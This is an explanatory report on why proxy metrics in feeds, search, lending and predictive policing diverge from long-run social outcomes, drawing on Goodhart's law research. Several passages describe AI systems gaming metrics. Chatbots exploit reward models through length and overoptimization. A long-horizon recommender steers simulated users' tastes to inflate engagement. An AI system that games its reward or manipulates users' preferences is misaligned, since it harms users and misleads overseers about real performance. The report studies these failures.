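# Gaps between performance metrics and long-run social outcomes in ranking and allocation systems

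## What ranking and allocation systems are scored on

A ranking system is software that decides which items a person sees and in what order, as in Google's search results or TikTok's video feed. An allocation system is software that decides, or helps decide, who receives a scarce good, such as a loan, a place in a care programme, or a seat at a popular school. Companies and public bodies judge both kinds of system by numbers they can collect quickly, such as the share of correct predictions, the number of clicks, or the number of people who return the next day.

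The numbers used to score these systems are proxy metrics, quantities that people can measure now and use in place of the goal, which is the outcome they care about. For example, a hospital that buys software to identify high-risk patients wants healthier patients, but a correct prediction helps only if it leads to better care. The proxy and the goal often improve together, which is why people use proxies. But engineers can also improve a proxy for years while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses, and they can't detect this from the proxy alone.

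### One pipeline, several tools

Researchers have mostly studied search, feeds, moderation and decision aids separately. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) groups them under the term "visibility allocation system", defined as any automated or partly automated system that decides which data to present to a given person. The system uses what people enter (ratings, filter settings) and what their behaviour suggests (clicks, watch time) to choose from a set of alternatives and arrange them on the screen. The paper uses "alternatives" rather than "items" because they may be people, such as job applicants, pupils or refugees.

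Designers build ranking and allocation systems from simpler tools. A filter keeps the alternatives that meet a condition, such as flats below a certain rent, and a sorting tool puts them in order. Search combines the two by retrieving documents that contain the words of a query and ranking them by estimated fit. A recommender system can use a person's past behaviour instead of a query to estimate what they would want. Moderation tools compare each post with a policy and then remove it, label it or show it to fewer people. Forecasting tools predict an outcome, such as a pupil's exam results at each of several schools. The family or official who chooses the school sees these predictions, so ranking becomes part of allocation.

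*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the feed of one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the software narrows a pool of billions of videos to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts what the user would do, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like or share the video. A formula called the value model combines these predictions into one score, using weights that reflect the platform's business goals. The app then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches about 120 for five seconds or more.

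Developers often build and test these tools one at a time. They test a comment filter for accuracy and for the satisfaction of the creators who use it, a search engine for precision and clicks, and a recommender for precision and recall. Ionescu and colleagues consider such tests vital for reliability, but criticize them for not accounting for time or for changes in the rest of the system.

### The basic metrics

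If a moderation tool reads 1,000 comments, of which 50 break the rules, and flags 40, 30 of them correctly, its precision, the share of flagged comments that break the rules, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking comments that it caught, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all comments that it classified correctly, is 97%, because it also left 940 harmless comments alone. Accuracy is the highest of the three figures but the least informative, because a tool that flagged nothing would still score 95%. Developers who want a single number that reflects both kinds of error can use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 67% here and zero for the tool that flags nothing.

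Search and recommendation systems are scored on the same ratios. If seven of the ten results on a page are relevant to the query, precision is 70%; if the index holds 100 relevant pages, recall for that page of results is 7%. In every case someone has to decide what counts as relevant or rule-breaking, so the figures measure agreement with that person's labels, and poor labels make them unreliable.

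For feeds, platforms rely more on what users do and how they feel about it. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define engagement, one of the usual measures, as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and it rests partly on participants' reports and partly on published or leaked company documents.

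Firms and researchers define engagement differently. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, defines it as the probability that a user plays anything in a given period. The study estimates that this probability would fall by 16% if Netflix replaced its recommendations with random ones, and by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles. This metric measures how often people find something to watch, but not whether they are glad afterwards that they watched it.

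Retention measures whether users keep coming back over weeks or months, rather than how they respond to a particular item. If 1,000 people open an app in January and 600 of them open it again in March, retention over the two months is 60%. Platforms commonly track it by counting daily or monthly active users.

Platforms survey users because satisfaction is hard to infer from behaviour. In an item-level survey, users answer a question about a single post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. If 640 of 800 respondents say a video was worth their time, its satisfaction score is 80%. In a user-level survey, people assess the service as a whole, as when YouTube invites them to rate their experience that day.

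### Four levels at which a metric can count

The claim that a platform maximises clicks can mean four different things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate by the decision that the metric informs.

| Level | What people use the metric to decide | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | The order of items in one person's feed | Each time the feed loads | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |
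| Launch test | Whether to release a new feature | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
| Holdout comparison | Whether a team has met its goals | 6–12 months | Change in views, daily active users and quality |
| Company-wide goal | What a team or the whole firm aims for | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, prevalence (the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content) |

A toy value model might have two terms, the predicted chance of a click and the predicted chance of a comment. Post A has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment; post B has 20% and 4%. If a comment counts twice as much as a click, A scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.32 and B scores 0.20 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.28, so A ranks first. Raising the weight on comments to 5 puts B first, 0.40 to 0.35, even though the predictions for both posts are unchanged. Real value models are typically built around the same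 kind of weighted sum, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

To make that change, an engineer would first run a launch test, giving the new weight to a random group of users for a week or two and comparing their clicks and views with those of users on the old weight. If the results are good, the change goes out to everyone except the holdout, a random group that stays on the old system. Months later, the team compares the holdout with everyone else to measure the combined effect of all its changes on daily use, while managers track the totals for all users.

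At each step, people use a metric they can measure sooner as a proxy for one that takes longer to measure, and the two are only loosely related. Platforms often want the weights that would maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Doing so by experiment would require many large, long trials, and past records mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users. Besides engagement, firms can use scores for quality, such as how informative or toxic a post is, at all four levels. Retention, though near the top of the hierarchy, is itself a proxy, because a person may return every day to a service that does them no good.

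### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each country picked the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on it "for control purposes".

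Goodhart meant his law half as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls it as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He gives two reasons why it applies so widely. People under a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target want to report success, so they may adjust their own conduct or hold back from acting when they notice manipulation.

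People now usually quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's (1997) essay on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the thing measured is damaged too. The more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

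These are rules of thumb, and they leave open how quickly and how much a metric degrades, and whether it degrades at all when nobody has a reason to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which optimizing a useful metric too hard stops helping or starts to do harm. Some of these have an exact mathematical form.

### Three distances between metric and outcome

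A long-run societal outcome is a condition of a whole population that develops over years and that people value for its own sake, such as health, knowledge, trust in one another, and access to scarce goods for those who need them. Ionescu and colleagues list the metrics that each group involved with a platform tends to watch. Users look at relevance and satisfaction, creators at clicks and reach, and the platform at accuracy, F1 scores and profit. For the general public, they list effects instead of metrics: polarised debate, unequal access to important information, the spread of misinformation, and a more uniform culture.

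Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that accurate prediction of individual behaviour can accompany bad social outcomes. Recommender systems learn from what people do, which is often a quick reaction and may differ from what they value or want on reflection. Lerman offers an argument and a research agenda rather than a new experiment, and acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed.

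The metrics differ from long-run social outcomes in three ways. They measure effects now rather than later, on the user rather than on everyone else, and of one tool rather than the whole system. The first difference is the most familiar. Facebook once removed some quality terms, including those for clickbait, from the formula that ranked the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views. After two years, Cunningham and colleagues report, they were less active. A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured dropping the quality terms.

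Effects on people other than the user are harder to capture in the data. Several platforms have kept some users on a feed ordered mainly by time for months or years and compared them with users on the normal feed. Those experiments measured effects on viewers, but not on the people who make the posts or on the viewers' peers. If publishers start writing angrier headlines because angrier headlines rank higher, both groups can see them, so comparing the groups will miss most of the change. The experiments also leave out voters who never open the app but live under a government that its users help elect.

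In the spring of 2022, the short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied tried to reduce late-night use with clips in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' scores for a random tenth of users, and removed it for each user once a clip had appeared. The bonus was effective at delivering the reminders, which reached 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the control group. But late-night use among the treated users rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

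Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the response to the clips that some viewers liked celebrity videos, which the feed had seldom offered them, and then supplied more. They infer this from the platform's logs, which record what kinds of video took up more of the feed afterwards. This explanation fits the persistence of the effect better than the appeal of one short clip does. Such loops are easy to overlook, even in a proposed design. Ionescu and colleagues point to one in software that recommends schools to families. Researchers identified that loop only about 15 years after others had proposed the software.

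## Why selecting hard on an imperfect metric can backfire

A metric can mislead even without feedback loops. Suppose a platform scores a fixed pool of posts and shows readers only the highest scorers. Nobody rewrites a post to raise its score, and readers' tastes stay the same. The chosen posts will usually still be worse than their scores suggest, and they can even be worse than posts picked at random.

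*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models this case as M = G + ξ, where M is an item's score on the metric, G is its value for the goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. A high M can come from a high G, a high ξ or a mixture of the two, and someone who sees only M can't tell which. The result of selecting on M depends largely on how common extreme values of G and ξ are.

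### Normal distributions

In the mildest case, G and ξ both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent, so knowing an item's value doesn't help predict its discrepancy. Suppose the correlation between M and G is 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. An item one standard deviation (SD) above the mean on the metric then averages half an SD above the mean on the goal. If an editor keeps the top 1% of items by metric, those items average 2.67 SD above the mean on the metric and 1.33 SD above it on the goal.

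That is half of what the metric indicates, but selection still helps. The average on the goal is 0.40 SD for the top half, 0.88 for the top tenth, 1.33 for the top 1% and 1.68 for the top 0.1%, so a stricter cut always gives better items on average. But the editor can no longer reliably rank the selected items by the metric. Within the top 1%, the correlation between M and G is only about 0.18. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as the cut gets stricter.

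### Heavy-tailed discrepancies

Extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that few items reach a very high score by luck alone. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth. If the discrepancy ξ has a heavy tail and the goal G does not, the items at the very top of the ranking are mostly those with extreme discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish weak Goodhart, in which further selection is useless for the goal, from strong Goodhart, in which it is harmful.

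Weak Goodhart occurs, for example, when G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and ξ follows an exponential distribution, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. Once the bar is above 1, no item can pass on G alone. Raising the bar further cuts every item's chance of passing by the same proportion, regardless of its G. The mix of items that pass therefore stays the same, and their average G levels off while the metric keeps rising.

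Strong Goodhart occurs when ξ follows a power law instead. Suppose the chance of a discrepancy larger than x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. At a bar of 2, the best item (G = 1) needs a discrepancy of 1 and the worst (G = 0) needs 2, so the best is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At a bar of 101, they need 100 and 101, and the best is only 1.03 times as likely to pass. As the bar rises, the average G of the items that pass climbs, then drops sharply back to the average of the whole pool, because good and bad items become almost equally likely to pass.

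El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the discrepancies between metric and goal are heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between metric and goal in the whole pool, selection can start to backfire when the share of items kept falls below √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49%, and at 0.99, at least the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal distributions, their corresponding limit at a correlation of 0.99 is about one item in 50 billion.

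The short-video app in the previous section selects 10 to 20 videos for each user from several million candidates, which is far stricter than selecting the top 1%. Exceeding the rule's limit signals a risk of harm but doesn't mean harm will occur, because the safe limit also depends on how the goal is distributed. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the rule would set the limit at one item in 256, but harm appeared only at about one in 4 million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, strict selection works very well, because most items with extreme scores also have extreme value.

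### When bad items have the largest discrepancies

In all of these cases, the damage is limited because the discrepancy between the metric and the goal is independent of the goal. A better item is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above the cutoff, so the chosen items can't be worse on average than the pool. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if an independent discrepancy has a much heavier tail than the goal, the chosen items' average value on the goal falls back to the pool's average as selection gets stricter, but no lower.

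In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal is independent of the discrepancy between metric and goal. With normal distributions, the goal still rises as selection tightens, though at a different speed, even as its correlation with the metric fades among those selected. They call this outcome benign Goodhart. They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that metric and goal are positively correlated before selection.

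When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, strict selection can be worse than none. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and large discrepancies tend to occur in items of low value. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal among selected items falls toward 0, the worst possible result. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter. Raising an already high threshold tenfold divides the average by about 100 for one tail and by about 1,000 for a lighter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the harm can be unlimited if the discrepancy's tail is heaviest for the worst items, even when the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

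These cases are constructed, but the same thing can happen without a heavy tail. For example, a pool of 10,000 posts might contain 9,900 whose score equals their value, with both spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other 100 are bait, with a score of 2 and a value of −1. The correlation between score and value is 0.57, which many analysts would consider respectable.

| Posts kept, by score | Mean score | Mean value |
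|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Top half | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Top fifth | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Top tenth | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Top 2% | 1.50 | About 0 |
| Top 1% | 2.00 | −1 |

Stricter selection helps until the platform is keeping only about a fifth of the posts. After that, each further cut removes good posts but no bait, until only bait is left. The mean score rises throughout, so the platform can't see the turning point from the metric. A random audit might also miss the problem. If staff check 50 random posts, there is a 60% chance that they find no bait and conclude that the score is perfect. Real rankings can also have bad items near the top. Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* found that 17.5% of Facebook's top content broke the company's own rules.

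### Four causes

Manheim and Garrabrant trace the breakdown between metric and goal to four causes, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck, so the selected items tend to be worse than their scores suggest. This affects every inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone, and considers this the easiest kind of Goodhart to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. Suppose films' true ratings average 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual viewers' ratings scatter around a film's true rating with a standard deviation of 1. A film that averages 4.9 stars from four viewers then has an expected true rating of 4.2. A film that averages 4.5 from 400 viewers has an expected true rating of 4.49 and should rank higher. If every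 score is equally noisy, the discount corrects the expected ratings but leaves the order unchanged.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Analysts may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. The bait posts are another example, since value equals score up to a score of 1 and is three points lower at a score of 2. Extremal failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones because the change is abrupt and lies outside the range observed so far.

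Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene rather than just choose among existing items. For instance, longer chatbot answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that developers who reward answers partly for length can end up with longer answers that are no better. Such failures can come from a wrong theory of cause and effect, but the intervention can also change a relationship that people had understood correctly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a developer builds so many windmills in a windy area that they slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simulation to illustrate how recommenders may similarly alter their users' tastes.

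Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Even if the authority that set a metric offers no reward, a person can exploit the metric by working out what it will select and making sure their product qualifies.

The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. Statistical correction handles much of the regressional kind, and checks on extreme cases can catch the extremal kind. Neither is enough for the other two, because a metric that passed every check on past items can still fail once someone intervenes or starts to game it.

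### Goals with parts left out

A metric can do harm by omitting things people care about, even if it measures everything else accurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that draw on limited resources. People always prefer more of each attribute, but they give a machine a proxy that counts only some of them, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

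Their example is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Suppose the feed starts with 1 on each of the two counted attributes and 7 on each of the two omitted ones, for an overall value of 16. As the machine shifts resources toward the counted attributes, it can bring the feed to 5 on all four. Overall value is now 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is only 10 and can still rise, so the machine continues until the counted attributes reach 7.07 each and the omitted ones reach 0. The proxy and overall value are now both 14.1, so overall value is lower than at the start.

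The theorem generalises this. For any level of overall value, however low, a machine that fully optimises the proxy will end up at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states whose overall value is at least that level. Removing a little of an omitted attribute frees resources to increase a counted one, which raises the proxy score. The highest proxy score of all must therefore lie outside these acceptable states, and a machine that keeps improving the proxy will eventually leave them.

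This depends on several assumptions:

- Every attribute competes with the others for the same resources.
- The proxy stays fixed, and the machine pursues it to the limit.
- At least one omitted attribute can become very bad before it reaches its minimum.
- A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when further gains in an attribute add less and less value or cost more and more.

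The loss in the feed example is modest because the machine gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, which shows how much the third assumption matters. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were mostly positive but questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The first assumption seems the most doubtful for real platforms. Removing spam, for example, may improve both revenue and well-being, and a platform with many such improvements left to make can raise its proxy for a long time without hurting anyone. The theorem is more relevant once a platform has used up these improvements.

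### When a proxy stays safe

Kwa and colleagues prove that the average goal value of the items that pass rises without limit as the bar rises, provided that the goal has no upper limit and the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently light tail. Both conditions on the discrepancy are necessary. For example, suppose the goal follows a normal distribution and the metric is exact except for items within 1 SD of the average, where it has normal noise that averages zero. This noise has a light tail but isn't independent of the goal. Above a high enough bar, almost every item that passes is a mediocre one with a lucky score, so the average goal value levels off at no more than about 1 SD above the overall average.

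Kwa and colleagues also checked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that developers train to score a chatbot's answers the way people would. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. Yet earlier research had found that chatbots get worse when developers push such scores too high. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the scores' errors depend on the quality of the answer. If so, checking the tails alone is not enough to ensure safety.

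A different kind of guarantee comes from staying close to the conditions in which someone measured the correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on what happens to the goal when a new system replaces an old one:

gain in goal ≥ (gain in metric − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are in SD, and r is the correlation between metric and goal under the old system. D measures how far the new system departs from the old, as the average squared proportional change in how often each situation occurs. It is zero if nothing changes. If a platform used to show all posts equally and now shows only the top half, D is 1. If it now shows only the top 1%, D is 99. For the pool with the bait posts, showing the top half has a guaranteed minimum of about zero and actually produces a gain of 0.7 SD. Showing the top 1% has a guaranteed minimum of 6.2 SD below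 the old average and actually produces a loss of 4.6 SD.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars were meant to improve traffic among human drivers, with average speed as the metric and total commuting time as the goal. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the cars optimised speed without restraint, they blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Total commuting time was about 25 times what it had been under the cars' original driving. With a penalty for departing from the original traffic patterns, it fell to about half its original level. In all five tasks, optimising the metric without restraint harmed the goal, while the best version of the penalty improved results. However, the researchers found the best strength for the penalty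 by checking results on the true goal, which designers usually can't do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest other ways to avoid the loss in their model. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because designers often don't know which attributes they have left out. People can also update the proxy often, so that it always counts the attributes where a small increase would help most. That works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. In the feed example, people would have to notice when the four attributes reached 5 and stop there.

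Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know in advance where to stop optimising a metric. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that this is impossible for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal or, therefore, know the tail of the discrepancy between that goal and the metric. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation as a matter of principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more narrowly that not every proxy becomes harmful, but that people need to validate each one under the selection pressure it will face.

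For a ranking system, that means testing items from the top of the ranking rather than from the whole pool. If staff checked 20 of the 200 highest-scoring posts in the bait example, they would expect about ten to be bait. This check works well when people can judge whether each post meets the goal, but it is much less useful for an outcome like community trust, which may depend on years of exposure to thousands of posts.

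## How systems change the people and data they are scored on

The bait posts in the previous section were in the pool before the platform started ranking. On a real platform, ranking by score gives people a reason to make more bait. It can also change what readers like and what data the platform collects about them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats users, creators and the recommender as one connected system. Recommendations affect what users do and what creators make, and the recommender then learns from the results. A metric can track its goal well when engineers test a system and badly a year later, because the system has since changed the users, posts and data it is scored on.

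### Predictions that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the bank's records seem to confirm the estimate.

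Machine learning normally looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. If using a model changes the data, the relevant figure is its performative risk, which is its average error on the data that its own use produces. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the first one produced.
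- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model causes can't show that the model is suboptimal. Engineers usually retrain when the data changes, but retraining a stable model on the data it causes would only return the same model, so retraining stops there.

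Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe loans. Suppose a bank predicts a 50% default risk for everyone and charges them all the same interest rate, and 70% of a risky group and 30% of a safe group default. If the bank then raises someone's predicted risk, it charges them a higher rate, which adds 0.2 points to their real risk for each point added to the prediction. Lowering the prediction has the opposite effect. A model trained on the old records predicts 70% for the risky group, but 74% then default. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 75%.

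| Model | Predicted defaults, risky group | Actual defaults, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First trained model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk but still has the lowest prediction error, because the higher interest rates push more of the risky group into default and so make that group easier to predict. Defaults in the safe group fall by the same amount, which widens the gap between the groups from 40 points to 53. The model is optimal only in prediction error, so a bank or regulator that cared about defaults or inequality would have to measure those separately.

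Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the data respond only weakly to the model and the error measure is well behaved, retraining converges and the stable and optimal models are close together. If the data respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, when an app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The app then predicts a clear road, and the drivers come back and jam it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

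These effects can all occur without anyone cheating, so *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law. Performative prediction covers any shift in the data caused by using a model, including self-fulfilling predictions.

### Two districts with nearly equal crime

A system can also change its data without changing the world, by deciding where people look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with one police officer and two districts. On each visit, the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so B should get 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4%.

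An urn represents the software's crime records, with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day has three steps:

1. The software draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district.
2. The software puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Crimes in the district the officer doesn't visit are not recorded that day. Suppose the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour. At first, 52.4% of the new balls are black, which matches B's share of crime. But as black balls accumulate, the officer is sent to B more often. By the time B gets 52.4% of the patrols, 54.8% of new balls are black, and when B gets 54.8% of the patrols, 57.1% are. The software in effect counts the difference in crime twice, because B has more crime per visit and also gets more visits.

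Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. If the crime rates are exactly equal, the share settles at a random level, with odds that depend on the starting balls. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

The proof doesn't show how long this takes. With rates as close as 10% and 11%, and 100 balls of each colour at the start, B's share takes about 135,000 patrols to reach 60%. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first district, although that district's correct share was 56.7%.

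Reports from residents reduce the error because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If they count as much as the officer's discoveries and reflect the true crime rates, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols in the first example, close to the correct 52.4%. For the Oakland districts, the same formula gives 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues point out that such software is useful only where crime rates differ, which is also where the feedback matters.

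Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in district B. In simulations, this simple correction brought patrols close to the correct shares in the urn model and in PredPol, a commercial program that several US cities used. But the correction assumes that discovered and reported crimes match the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are skewed by area and type of crime. They did not test the correction in a working police department.

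### Users whose tastes shift

A rise in a feed's engagement metric looks the same whether the recommender has found better matches for a user's tastes or those tastes have shifted toward things that are easier to supply.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to compare a short-sighted recommender, trained to satisfy users' current tastes, with a long-horizon one, trained to maximise total engagement over a series of recommendations. The long-horizon recommender can benefit from showing an item that gets little engagement now if it moves the user toward tastes that bring more engagement later. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Their choices were also easier to predict when they held certain tastes, so the recommender could increase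 engagement by steering them toward those tastes.

The researchers then valued users' choices in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement (tastes at the time) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
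| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by about 30% but left users with items that had no value by their original tastes. The penalty reversed that loss of value but moderately reduced engagement. Neither of the alternative measures is ideal, since people often change their tastes for good reasons, and Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed. They also designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would be rewarded, and they caution that this won't be true everywhere. Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the long-horizon recommender, is still largely experimental in commercial recommenders, according to De Pasquale and colleagues, but the short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less.

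A designer who knows that tastes shift can still misjudge by how much. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, each item is a number, and a user's current taste is a weighted average of an inborn taste of 0.2 and everything the user has seen so far. The designer believes that the inborn taste weighs as much as 50 items, but it weighs only as much as five, so recommendations change the user's taste much faster than the designer expects. The designer tries 100,000 versions of a recommender and picks the one with the highest predicted satisfaction over 100 rounds. Its predicted score is 61,099, but its true score is 986, while the best version would have scored 56,539. Across all versions, predicted and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The gap is this large partly because the scoring formula rewards an exact match about 1,000 times as much as a miss by 0.1.

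There is less evidence from real people. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing what people saw affected their mood, beliefs and preferences. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders shift preferences in harmful ways in practice.

The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer, because it followed the loop in a live system. Before the campaign, the app had little data on how some users would respond to celebrity videos, much as the police software had no data from the district without a patrol. The campaign changed at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. Yet eight weeks after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group, although the effect on total use had faded. Over those eight weeks, games also had a 3.9% larger share of the feed than in the control group, while the share for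 books was 2.4% smaller and for current affairs 1.3% smaller.

In almost every category, users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered. This could be because the videos better matched their existing tastes or because they increasingly wanted to use the app. Viewing logs alone aren't enough to tell which, so the experiment doesn't show that users' underlying preferences changed.

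### Creators who adapt

Creators have the clearest reason to respond to a metric, because their income may depend on it. Website owners, for example, have long used spam to raise their search rankings. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who compete to have a platform recommend their posts. Each creator chooses how much quality to provide and how much to rely on tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and they leave if a post is worse for them than doing something else.

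In a simple version, a post's engagement is its quality plus its tricks, and its benefit to the user is its quality minus its tricks, plus 1 for the basic appeal of any post. A creator who uses 1.5 units of tricks must add 0.5 units of quality to keep the user, whose benefit is then 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. More quality would help the user, but it takes the creator less effort to raise engagement by adding tricks and just enough quality to offset them. Posts with more tricks therefore also tend to have more quality, and users gain little from either.

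Several surprising results follow:

- Users can be worse off than with random recommendations. If the platform picks at random, creators have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, so users get the basic benefit of 1. That is more than the post with 1.5 units of tricks gives them.
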